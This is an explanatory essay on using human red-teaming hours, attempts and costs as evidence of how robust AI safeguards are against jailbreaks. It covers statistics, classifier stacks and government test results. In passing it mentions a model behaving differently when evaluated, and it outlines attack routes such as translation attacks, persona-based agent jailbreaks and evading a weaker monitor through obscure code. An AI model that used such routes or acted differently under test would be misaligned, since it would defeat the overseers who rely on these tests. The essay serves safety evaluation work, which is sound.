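# Human red-teaming effort as a measure of AI safeguard robustness

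## Human red-teaming and what its effort is taken to show

Human red-teaming means having people attack an AI system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US military used "red team" as early as the 1960s for modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour, and how computer security later borrowed the term. Red-teamers of AI systems often test whether people can get a chatbot to give help that its developer wants it to withhold, for instance with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers and government institutes increasingly report the results as amounts of effort, meaning how many hours, attempts, people or dollars it took to get past the safeguards, or how many were used without success.

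### The layers that red-teamers attack

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep that person out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Developers usually run several at once. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a plausible stack for a hypothetical developer, and it is easiest to understand by following a user through it:

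- At sign-up, identity checks make it hard to return under another name after a ban.
- An input classifier, a separate automated system, screens each request, rejects the harmful ones and logs them.
- The model itself has been through refusal training, so it tends to decline harmful requests that reach it.
- An output classifier reads the request and the answer together and blocks harmful answers.
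- Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a ban, and in the worst cases a report to the police.
- The developer adds newly discovered attacks to the training data of the model and the classifiers, in this example every 24 hours. This is patching.

Many developers also monitor offline, searching stored conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the combination "defence in depth", a security term meaning that no layer is perfect but an attacker has to get past all of them.

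Each layer hinders an attacker in a different way. A classifier makes them spend more time on prompting, a ban makes them lose an account and perhaps a false identity, and patching can wipe out a technique that took days to find. A test that switches bans off so that red-teamers can keep working therefore leaves out some of the effort a real attacker would need. Clymer and colleagues propose telling red-teamers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team would work out how long it takes to get round a ban.

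### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to block. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much blocked help they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if it gets no further than that margin or the ambiguous cases next to it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

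Universal jailbreaks get most of the attention because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one whenever a question isn't covered by the last. Anthropic makes a similar point in its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, saying that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

Researchers agree on the general idea of a universal jailbreak but set different thresholds for it. Clymer and colleagues require it to turn any question into a prompt that gets the same answer unrestricted access would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifier defences, requires one strategy that works on all eight of its target questions, and counts an answer as a success if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which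 compares several companies' models, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. A technique that works on 80% of cyber requests and on nothing else would be universal by the leaderboard's definition but might well fail the eight-question test. A report that no universal jailbreak was found is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold applied.

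### One campaign, four figures

A campaign is one organised period of red-teaming with fixed rules, targets and participants. Even a single campaign produces several measures of robustness, and these may disagree.

Two red-teamers attack two systems, A and B. One is a specialist who charges $200 an hour, and the other is a newcomer who charges $40. Each spends ten hours on each system, trying to get useful answers to the same ten harmful requests. On System A, the specialist finds a technique after two hours. It works on only two of the requests, but it works well on those, and the pair use it repeatedly. On System B, the newcomer gets the first success after five hours, and by the end the pair have one success on each of six requests.

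| | System A | System B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes / attempts | 30 / 200 | 6 / 200 | |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 15% | 3% | B |
| Break rate | 2 of 10 requests (20%) | 6 of 10 requests (60%) | A |
| Time to first jailbreak | 2 hours | 5 hours | B |
| Cost of first jailbreak | $400 | $200 | A |

The attack success rate is successful attempts divided by all attempts. The break rate is the share of targets, here requests, on which at least one attempt succeeded. Time to first jailbreak is the working time until the first success, counting here only the person who found it, and the cost is that time multiplied by the fee. Two of these figures favour A and two favour B. An attacker who needs one particular answer many times would prefer to attack A, if that answer is one of the two that leak, while one who needs answers to a range of questions would prefer B.

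The results depend on the rules as much as on the systems. If the organisers had told both people to move on after succeeding on a request, the 28 repeat successes on System A would not have happened. That would leave 2 successes in 172 attempts, or about 1%, and A would also do better than B on ASR. If only a universal jailbreak counted, defined as one technique that works on at least eight of the ten requests, neither system would have been broken, and the organisers could report only that 20 hours of work on each had found no universal jailbreak.

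Published research on automated jailbreaks often uses "attack success rate" to mean the share of requests on which any attempt succeeded, which is a break rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. The paper uses 392 because a well-known comparison gave one attack method that many tries per request and another only one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively.

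They also ran a test without a jailbreak, putting 160 plain requests to Llama 2, an older open model, and sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one answer each. Human red-teamers learn as they go, so the formula does not describe them exactly, but their break rate also tends to climb with the number of attempts and is almost impossible to interpret without that number.

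### From effort to robustness

Most reports of human red-teaming rest on the inference that a safeguard is robust if skilled people worked hard to break it and had little success. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that the safeguards of the company's new model were strong, partly because thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had not produced a universal jailbreak. The UK government drew a similar conclusion when the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which it called a roughly 40-fold improvement.

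Each hour that capable red-teamers spend without success makes it less likely that an easy way past the safeguard exists, because they would probably have found it. A single success proves that the safeguard can be broken, and it hardly matters who extracted the harmful answer or how long they took. But a failure is evidence about other attackers only if the testers resemble those attackers and tried hard, the success criterion matches the harm, and the tested system is the deployed one.

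Using red-teaming effort as evidence of robustness assumes that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes, as a claim to defend, that individual red-teamers are more competent on average than the novices it covers and have comparable resources and good incentives. Their novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The assumption is fairly easy to meet for such novices, but for state attackers it may be false and is hard to check. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match nation-state actors, whose real abilities are classified.

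Logged hours alone are a poor guide to how hard red-teamers tried. Feffer and colleagues describe crowdworkers on a time limit who kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones alone. Some participants may not be attacking at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts red-teaming queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to filter out people who might be using the bounty programme for something else.

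Red-teaming effort is evidence of protection against a harm only if the success criterion matches that harm, and the requests tested may be the wrong ones. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute explains that companies have hardened their models against a subset of misuse requests. A model can therefore look very robust in its system card (the developer's published test report) while people online quickly get toxic output from it. Both can be true if the system card's claim covers only, say, biological weapons, but a reader could easily take it to cover every kind of harmful request.

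The judging of answers may also be wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an automated attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers they reviewed from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into English. A judge can also be equally accurate on two systems and still rank them wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other.

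Red-teaming effort is evidence of a deployed system's robustness only if the tested system is the same as the deployed one. Safeguards change after release, sometimes within weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 the same month it launched the model, after outside researchers reported a bypass. That change strengthened the safeguards but blocked more harmless requests, and other changes can weaken them. Clymer and colleagues also raise the concern that a model might behave differently in an evaluation than in use.

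How much a false premise matters depends on the claim. Red-teaming can support the claim that novices will not get through this month even if the testers differ considerably from real attackers. Almost any such difference undermines the claim that nobody will get through, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

### Why use people at all

Software can generate and send attack prompts far faster than any person, but people are still used for red-teaming, partly because they add variety. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), found that automated search scales well but often lacks diversity. It treats the two approaches as complementary, since people devise strategies that guide the search, and the search finds prompts from which people can generalise. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, search with expert guidance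 found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on the two models that proved susceptible. This is an argument for human knowledge more than for having people write prompts by hand, and it would weaken if automated attackers could supply that knowledge themselves.

The other reason is that if the concern is a human attacker, human hours and wages translate fairly directly into what an attack would cost, while a count of machine queries has to be converted first.

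### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, doubt that much can be concluded from red-teaming as companies and researchers have publicly described it. They examined six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the DEF CON hacker conference, and they surveyed about a hundred research papers. The exercises varied in almost every respect. Some had a specific goal, such as finding national security risks, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some teams were handpicked experts, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Other teams were crowdworkers who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six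 found problems, and no developer decided against release.

They conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about a model's safety "verges on security theater", a show of protection that mostly reassures regulators. They propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise: which version of the model is being tested and against what threat, who is on the team, and whether the team's resources match a realistic adversary's. At a minimum, they want every report to state the resources spent, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer fixed as a result, and what other evaluations the system went through.

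The evidence for this criticism is limited to public documents about early systems, and the paper acknowledges that companies may do better work privately. Practice has also changed since then. The AI Security Institute now recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, and preferably against whom, before they gather any evidence, and that third parties gather or check that evidence. The criticism still applies directly to effort figures, because readers cannot check the four premises from an hour count without a stated goal, team and criterion. Anthropic's statement of June 2026, for example, gave one combined total for government testers, outside organisations and the company's own staff, though it was a short public notice and not a test report.

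Feffer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue. In all six of their cases, it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

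## Estimating resistance from the time to a first jailbreak

A red team that breaks a system after seven hours might have needed two hours or forty if its members had tried their ideas in a different order. Statisticians would therefore treat the time to first jailbreak as a random variable, which varies by chance from one campaign to the next, and use the observed times to estimate how long similar teams would usually need.

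The idea comes from reliability engineering, which estimates how long a machine or program will run before it fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed doing the same for security. Official security ratings at the time were based on the protections built into a system, and the paper sought to measure how well the system would resist attack. Its main change was to replace the system's running time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can go without a breach indefinitely. The paper defines effort to include the attacker's time, money, experience and ability. Its "security function" is the probability that a system withstands a given amount of effort.

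### Survival and hazard

The security function for jailbreaks, usually called the survival function, S(*t*), is the probability that red-teamers have found no jailbreak after *t* hours of work. If S(10) is 0.6, six in ten comparable campaigns would not have found a jailbreak after ten hours. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per hour of finding a jailbreak, given that the red-teamers have not yet found one. Survival never rises over time, but the hazard rate can rise, fall or stay the same.

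The simplest assumption is that it stays the same. People who have worked for 50 hours without success are then exactly as likely to succeed in the next hour as they were in the first. The survival function follows from this:

1. Divide the *t* hours into short intervals of length *d*. The chance of a find in any one interval is about *hd*, so the chance of no find is 1 − *hd*.
2. There are *t*/*d* intervals, and the red-teamers must come away empty-handed from all of them. The probability of that is (1 − *hd*)^(*t*/*d*).
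3. As the intervals get shorter, this expression approaches e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. So S(*t*) = e^(−*ht*), which statisticians call an exponential distribution.

The mean time to first jailbreak is then 1/*h*. With a hazard of 0.1 per hour, the mean is 10 hours, but individual campaigns vary widely even when the same people attack the same system. About one in twenty would succeed within half an hour, and another one in twenty would take more than 30 hours.

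### A thousand hours without a jailbreak

Under a constant hazard, finding no jailbreak in *T* hours puts a lower limit on the mean time to a first jailbreak. If the true mean is *m*, the probability of finding none in that time is e^(−*T*/*m*). The 95% lower limit is the value of *m* at which this probability is 5%, since a shorter mean would make the probability even smaller. Setting e^(−*T*/*m*) equal to 0.05 gives *T*/*m* = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about *T*/3. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures*, a reference page for reliability engineers, gives an equivalent formula.

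A thousand hours of red-teaming without a jailbreak support only a mean time to first jailbreak of at least 334 hours. If the mean were 334 hours, one attacker working a single 40-hour week would have an 11% chance of success. To claim a mean of 1,000 hours, a developer would need about 3,000 hours without a jailbreak. These illustrative figures assume a constant hazard, which real campaigns may not have.

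If red-teamers find no jailbreaks, the result sets no upper limit on a safeguard's resistance, because an unbreakable system would produce the same result. AFIT's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice*, a guide for people who test equipment, notes that the mean time to failure can't be estimated without any failures and that the lower limit may be too low to inform a decision. It recommends Bayesian analysis, which starts from a probability distribution based on earlier evidence and updates it with the test results. For a new safeguard, the earlier evidence would probably come from red-teaming its predecessors, so the estimate would depend partly on how similar the analyst thought the old and new safeguards were.

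### One jailbreak, and a comparison of two systems

A single jailbreak gives only a very rough estimate of the mean time needed to find one. If red-teamers find their first jailbreak at 7 hours and stop, the best estimate of the mean is 7 hours, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 276 hours. If the mean were 1.9 hours, only 2.5% of campaigns would take 7 hours or longer, and if it were 276 hours, only 2.5% would succeed within 7 hours.

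Comparisons between systems are even less reliable, because both times are uncertain. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to break one system and 7 hours to break another, a 42-fold difference. (The numbers are illustrative, though the UK government's roughly 40-fold improvement also compares minutes with hours.) If both systems had the same hazard, the second would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in one comparison out of 43. Dividing the second system's time by 42 is equivalent to multiplying its hazard by 42, so the first system's time is shorter than the result with probability 1/(1 + 42).

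By the same reasoning, chance inflates the ratio more than 39-fold in one comparison out of 40 and shrinks it more than 39-fold equally often. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,640. Two finds are just enough to suggest that the second system is harder to break, but not enough to show whether it is slightly harder or a thousand times harder.

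The estimate improves quickly with more finds. If ten people of similar skill each worked alone until they succeeded, and took 7 hours on average, the interval for the mean would narrow to 4.1–14.6 hours. That would take about 70 hours of work, far less than the thousand clean hours above, and would provide much more information about the mean.

### Where a constant hazard fails

Littlewood and colleagues think a constant hazard is plausible for ordinary software failures. A program receives a long stream of inputs, each has a tiny chance of triggering a fault, and the chance doesn't depend much on what came before. They doubt that this holds for attackers, who choose their inputs.

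An attacker will probably start with the ideas that seem most likely to work, so the easy jailbreaks are found early and the hazard falls as the good ideas run out. Someone who has failed for 50 hours is trying less promising ideas, and their next hour is less likely to produce a jailbreak than their first was. The *T*/3 rule assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard is falling, a thousand hours without a jailbreak may be better evidence about the next thousand than the rule implies, but they are weaker evidence about what a new person with different ideas would find on the first day.

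Differences in skill can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant for every individual. Suppose half the people in a pool are specialists who take 2 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and half are novices who take 200. In the first hour, the average hazard is about 25% per hour. After ten hours, nearly all the specialists have succeeded, so almost everyone still searching is a novice and the average hazard is below 1% per hour. An analyst who saw only the pooled results might conclude that the system was getting harder to break.

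*Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines an automated attack that tries many variations of each prompt, and it plots the share of prompts still unbroken after a given number of tries. The curve is not exponential at first, because the prompts differ in difficulty and the easy ones are broken early. It becomes exponential only when the hardest prompt accounts for most of the remaining share, which takes more tries in larger sets.

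Learning, by contrast, raises the hazard. Littlewood and colleagues describe an attacker who guesses from a finite list of passwords without repeating any. Each failure shortens the list, so the next guess is more likely to succeed. Red-teamers learn from refusals more loosely, and only if there is a jailbreak to find. The two tendencies may roughly cancel out and leave a constant hazard, but Littlewood and colleagues treat that as a question for experiments.

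*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 13 computer engineering students attacked a network of 22 workstations that other people were using normally. Almost half of the students' reports of attacks and breaches came in the first days of the seven-week experiment, and about two-thirds of the methods were standard ones, most of which the students already knew. This looks like a falling hazard, but the students also put in less work as the weeks went by, and some stopped once they had full control of the system, so the decline in reports may partly reflect reduced effort.

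In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. They have little success while learning the system, much more while applying standard attacks, and little again once they have to invent new ones. In a companion article, *Security intrusion process*, Jonsson and Olovsson attributed breaches in the learning phase to luck. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. This is probably the best empirical support for a constant hazard, but it covers only the time between breaches in the middle phase, whereas the time to a first jailbreak includes the learning phase. A safeguard already trained against the standard techniques may have no productive middle phase, so red-teamers would go straight from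 learning to invention.

Phases like these matter when organisers add up the hours of several people. If the hazard is constant and the same for everyone, ten people working for one hour are equivalent to one person working for ten. Littlewood and colleagues derive this result and call the assumptions behind it "very naïve". In the mixed pool of specialists and novices, ten people drawn at random have an 89% chance of finding a jailbreak in an hour each, since at least one of them is very likely to be a specialist, while one person drawn at random has a 52% chance in ten hours. One person working longer does better if the attack needs preparation. Suppose nobody can succeed in the first three hours and the hazard is 0.2 per hour after that. Ten people working for an hour each will find nothing, while one person has a 75% chance in ten hours. Ten people may also start with the same few ideas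 and largely repeat each other's work.

Thousands of hours of red-teaming in many short sessions are good evidence against easy jailbreaks that someone with the right background would spot quickly, but weak evidence against jailbreaks that take a dedicated person three weeks to build. If the developer patches the system partway through, the hazard changes, so hours from before and after the patch don't belong in one total.

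Littlewood and colleagues make two further points that apply to deployed systems. First, a system's owner faces many attackers in succession, most of whom give up early. Provided that attackers don't learn from one another, the hazard per unit of total effort could be roughly constant for the owner even if it falls for each attacker. Second, some systems may withstand unlimited effort, so the survival function might never reach zero. The mean time would then be infinite, and it would be more useful to report the survival function at a stated number of hours.

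### Campaigns that end without a success

A campaign that ends without a jailbreak is a censored observation. Its organisers know that the time to first jailbreak is longer than the time spent, but not how much longer. Leaving out such campaigns, or treating their stopping times as times to first jailbreak, makes a system look easier to break than it is.

The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which doesn't assume a constant hazard. Suppose six red-teamers work separately on one system for up to ten hours each. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 9 hours. One leaves after 4 hours without a jailbreak, and two reach the ten-hour limit without one. At each success, the estimator multiplies the previous survival estimate by the share of people still searching who didn't succeed at that moment.

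| Hour | What happened | Searching just before | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Jailbreak | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 4 | One person leaves | 5 | 83% |
| 5 | Jailbreak | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 9 | Jailbreak | 3 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |
| 10 | Two people reach the limit | 2 | 42% |

The person who left at hour 4 counts among the searchers until then and is excluded from later calculations. Averaging only the three successful times gives 5.3 hours but ignores the half of the red-teamers who did not succeed. If the hazard is assumed to be constant, dividing all 40 hours worked by the three jailbreaks gives a mean of about 13 hours.

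The estimator assumes that people who leave early had the same prospects of finding a jailbreak as those who stayed. A fixed time limit doesn't violate this assumption, but volunteers may quit because they have run out of ideas. The survival estimate would then be too low, because the remaining searchers would be more likely to succeed than those who quit.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to jailbreaks of AI agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks. The study uses AI models as attackers and counts strategies instead of hours. For each harmful task, one model drafts a series of strategies, each built around an innocent-looking persona, and another tries them one at a time in conversation with the target. Two judging models check whether the target has refused and whether each step is complete. The attack stops at the first strategy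 that fully succeeds, or after ten strategies of up to ten turns each. The test set has 44 harmful behaviours, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts.

One paper measures time to first jailbreak as the number of the first successful strategy, and censors a prompt at ten if all ten strategies fail. It plots a discovery function, Dis(*s*), which is the probability of a jailbreak at or before strategy *s*, or one minus survival. It also proposes a single summary figure, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), which is the sum of Dis(*s*) over all strategies up to the budget. With a budget of ten, a prompt adds 10 to the total before averaging if the first strategy jailbreaks it, 1 if only the tenth does, and 0 if none does.

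RMJD can distinguish between systems with the same break rate. Suppose attackers break half of the prompts on each of two systems, always at the first strategy on one and always at the tenth on the other. The break rate is 50% for both, but RMJD is 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. RMJD depends on the budget, so a value over ten strategies can't be compared with one over five. It also combines how many prompts attackers break with how early they break them. An RMJD of 5 could mean that they broke half the prompts immediately, or nearly all of them around the middle of the budget.

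Of the five models tested in English, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to jailbreak, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most resistant. The order was the same regardless of the number of strategies. On prompts without hints about which tools to use, the attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts the attackers eventually broke, was 83% for Qwen3-Next and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

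Talokar and colleagues also compare hazards between languages with a Cox model, a regression method that estimates how much a factor multiplies the hazard, without assuming that the hazard is constant or follows any other particular pattern over time. On Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English (a 95% interval). On Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. The same method could compare two safeguards, or specialists with novices. It assumes that the multiplier stays the same throughout, which would be wrong if specialists were far ahead in the first hour and no better than novices by the twentieth.

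We can learn little about human red-teamers from these results. Every prompt in the experiment ran until success or the tenth strategy, so no prompt was dropped early and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is just the share of prompts broken so far. The estimator would be more useful in a human campaign, where people join and leave at different times.

### Hours, attempts or money

The meaning of all these calculations depends on the unit of effort. Clock hours are easy to verify, but they include breaks and sleep and don't account for how many people were working. A team of five that succeeds after one eight-hour day has used eight clock hours and 40 working hours. Working hours are closer to the effort an attacker would need, but someone has to record them.

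Red-teamers often record their own hours, and these reports can be wrong in either direction. Olovsson and colleagues found clear evidence that some of their students underestimated their working time. Some students included planning, while others counted only the time they spent directly using the system. Several said it was hard to assign hours to a particular attack because they had several under way at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the forerunner of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reconstructs total hours from query logs, but its estimate relies on participants' own reports, which may overstate the time they spent.

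Attempts have the advantage that the system can count them exactly. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the mathematics is almost the same as for a constant hazard, and *n* failed attempts put a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on that chance. But attempts differ even more than hours do. A red-teamer who sends 500 slight variations of one failed idea learns far less than they would from 500 independent failures. The students' network logged more than 73,000 commands and programs from the attackers. Software ran most of these automatically, and the log did not capture the attackers' planning or their work on other computers. A count of attempts also leaves out the days someone spends developing a technique on a different model before prompting the target.

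Measuring effort in dollars can put people of different skill on one scale. If a specialist at $200 an hour finds jailbreaks five times as fast as a newcomer at $40, the two have the same hazard per dollar, so their spending can be added together even though their hours can't. Wages rarely match jailbreaking skill this closely, and some people do the work for free. The total should also include the cost of computing and new accounts. Olovsson and colleagues had hoped to combine time, expertise and other resources into a single measure of effort, but after the pilot they still didn't know how.

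## Timed tests by expert red-teamers

The UK government's claim of a roughly 40-fold improvement comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The institute, a government body, has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. Its red-teamers work by arrangement with the AI companies, and by the time of the report they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

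That result doesn't depend on timing, and it's probably the most secure finding in the report's chapter on safeguards. Its weak point is the word "every", because the chapter doesn't give the number of systems that went through safeguard testing. The institute had studied more than 30 systems across all its research, so the number could be thirty or a handful.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The 40-fold figure comes from tests of two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. On the earlier model, Model A, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability, and the attack worked 98% of the time. On Model B, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which worked 89% of the time.

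The ten-minute figure excludes the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack, while the seven-hour figure includes the time spent inventing a new one. Part of the 40-fold rise is therefore the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. Defenders still gain a lot when attackers have to invent a new attack, because many more people can copy one than invent one. But the gain depends on the new jailbreak staying secret or the developer patching it. Otherwise, the next person to attack Model B might also need only minutes.

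The institute attributes the progress to several companies adding layers of safeguards. It mentions new safety training (such as OpenAI's "deliberative alignment"), real-time monitoring (such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers), and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It doesn't say whether the same company made both models. If different companies made them, some of the 40-fold rise could reflect a difference between companies rather than progress over six months.

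The testers may also have improved. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's red team, said in his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders make progress. The people who attacked Model B were therefore probably better at it than those who attacked Model A, in which case comparing the times understates how much the safeguards improved. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

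The institute is clearer about what counted as success than about who did the work. It says its universal jailbreaks work across a range of malicious requests and extract forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. For Models A and B, however, it reports how often the model complied, and it warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. The attack on Model A reached a 98% success rate, and the attack on Model B ended at a lower one. The seven hours spent on Model B would presumably have been longer if the expert had continued until that attack also reached 98%.

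The chapter doesn't give the number of requests in the test or the number of experts. "Seven hours of expert effort" could mean one person's working day or several people's hours added together. The institute also doesn't describe the access its testers had. The search would be shorter if they could see which layer had blocked them, or if the company had switched off account bans.

Each of the two times seems to come from a single jailbreak discovery, so the 42-fold ratio between them is compatible with almost any true ratio above one. For the automated tasks elsewhere in the report, the institute generally ran each task ten times per model and showed error bars. It can't repeat a jailbreak search this way with the same expert, who already knows the attack. A repeat needs another expert who hasn't heard about it, and a small team that shares its findings soon runs out of such people.

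### Differences between companies, topics and kinds of access

The 40-fold rise is for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and compares two models that the institute chose as an example of progress. The other times it published show that the size of the rise depends heavily on which models are compared. All are for finding a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards.

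| What the institute compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

All three rows list the same figure of 5 hours. It may come from one test of one model, in which case the table contains four finds rather than six.

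The institute attributes the difference between companies mostly to how much each one invests in building and testing its defences, and to which systems it chooses to protect with its best techniques. The gap between topics arises partly because a company may train a separate monitoring model to catch only biological requests, so other requests reach the main model without that check. The institute also considers biology easier to block, because dangerous biological requests overlap less with harmless ones than dangerous requests in some other areas do. Coverage was uneven even within one category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

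An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can run it on their own computers, so they can cheaply remove its refusal training and disable any monitoring, and the developer can't patch it afterwards. The 20 minutes is still longer than the 10 minutes the testers needed for non-biological misuse on a closed model. Keeping the weights private gave little protection where the company had added few other safeguards.

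More recent evidence suggests that companies' safeguards still differed widely in July 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are in dollars, so they can't be compared directly with the institute's times.

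### Do smarter models resist better?

Davies recalled that when he started in the field, people thought more capable models might understand situations well enough to refuse harmful requests without further safeguards. To test this, the institute plotted models from six companies by their scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and their robustness to attacks that people devised in a public competition for breaking AI agents, which the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies acknowledged a slight upward trend, but it was much smaller than the 40-fold rise in time.

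The chart uses the average success rate of selected attacks rather than the time taken to break each model, and breaking an agent in a competition is a different task from building a universal jailbreak for biology. GPQA is also a narrow measure of capability, and Davies called it flawed. The 30-fold gap between topics on a single model is better evidence for his conclusion that investment matters more than intelligence. The model's general capability can't explain why biology took five hours and the other topic ten minutes.

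Greater capability could make a system easier to attack. In the institute's example, an attacker and a model converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. The company would have to upgrade the monitor along with the model to keep the system as robust as before.

### Six hours on GPT-5.5

In 2026, the institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports in its system card that the testers found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak drew out forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn conversations where the model was working as an agent.

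This criterion is demanding in that the attack had to work on the whole set, but OpenAI chose the queries and doesn't say in the card how many there were. The six hours are close to the seven on Model B, though the comparison is loose because the earlier test was about biology. A more interesting comparison may be with the ten minutes it took to find an attack for non-biological misuse on one model in 2025. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI had put a two-stage monitor around its cyber answers. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether to block it. A rise from minutes to hours is what one would expect if safeguards improve where developers invest in them, but each time comes from a single attack on a different model, and the institute didn't say which non-biological requests it had used.

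OpenAI then made "several updates to the safeguard stack", which it doesn't describe. The institute could not verify that they worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. There is therefore no published red-teaming time for the safeguards that users got, only for the version before these updates.

Verification could have meant replaying the institute's jailbreak against the new version, which would show whether OpenAI had blocked that attack, or timing a new search, which would show how hard the updated system was to break. Only a new search would give a figure comparable with the six hours, and even then the expert would have an advantage from having broken the earlier version.

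OpenAI also commissioned other outside experts to attack the cyber safeguards, and reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. For biology, it reports that sustained expert work got harmful answers out of the model itself, but that the monitoring around the model caught the relevant jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the experts spent in either case. Both results show that known attacks no longer work, which is the weaker kind of verification.

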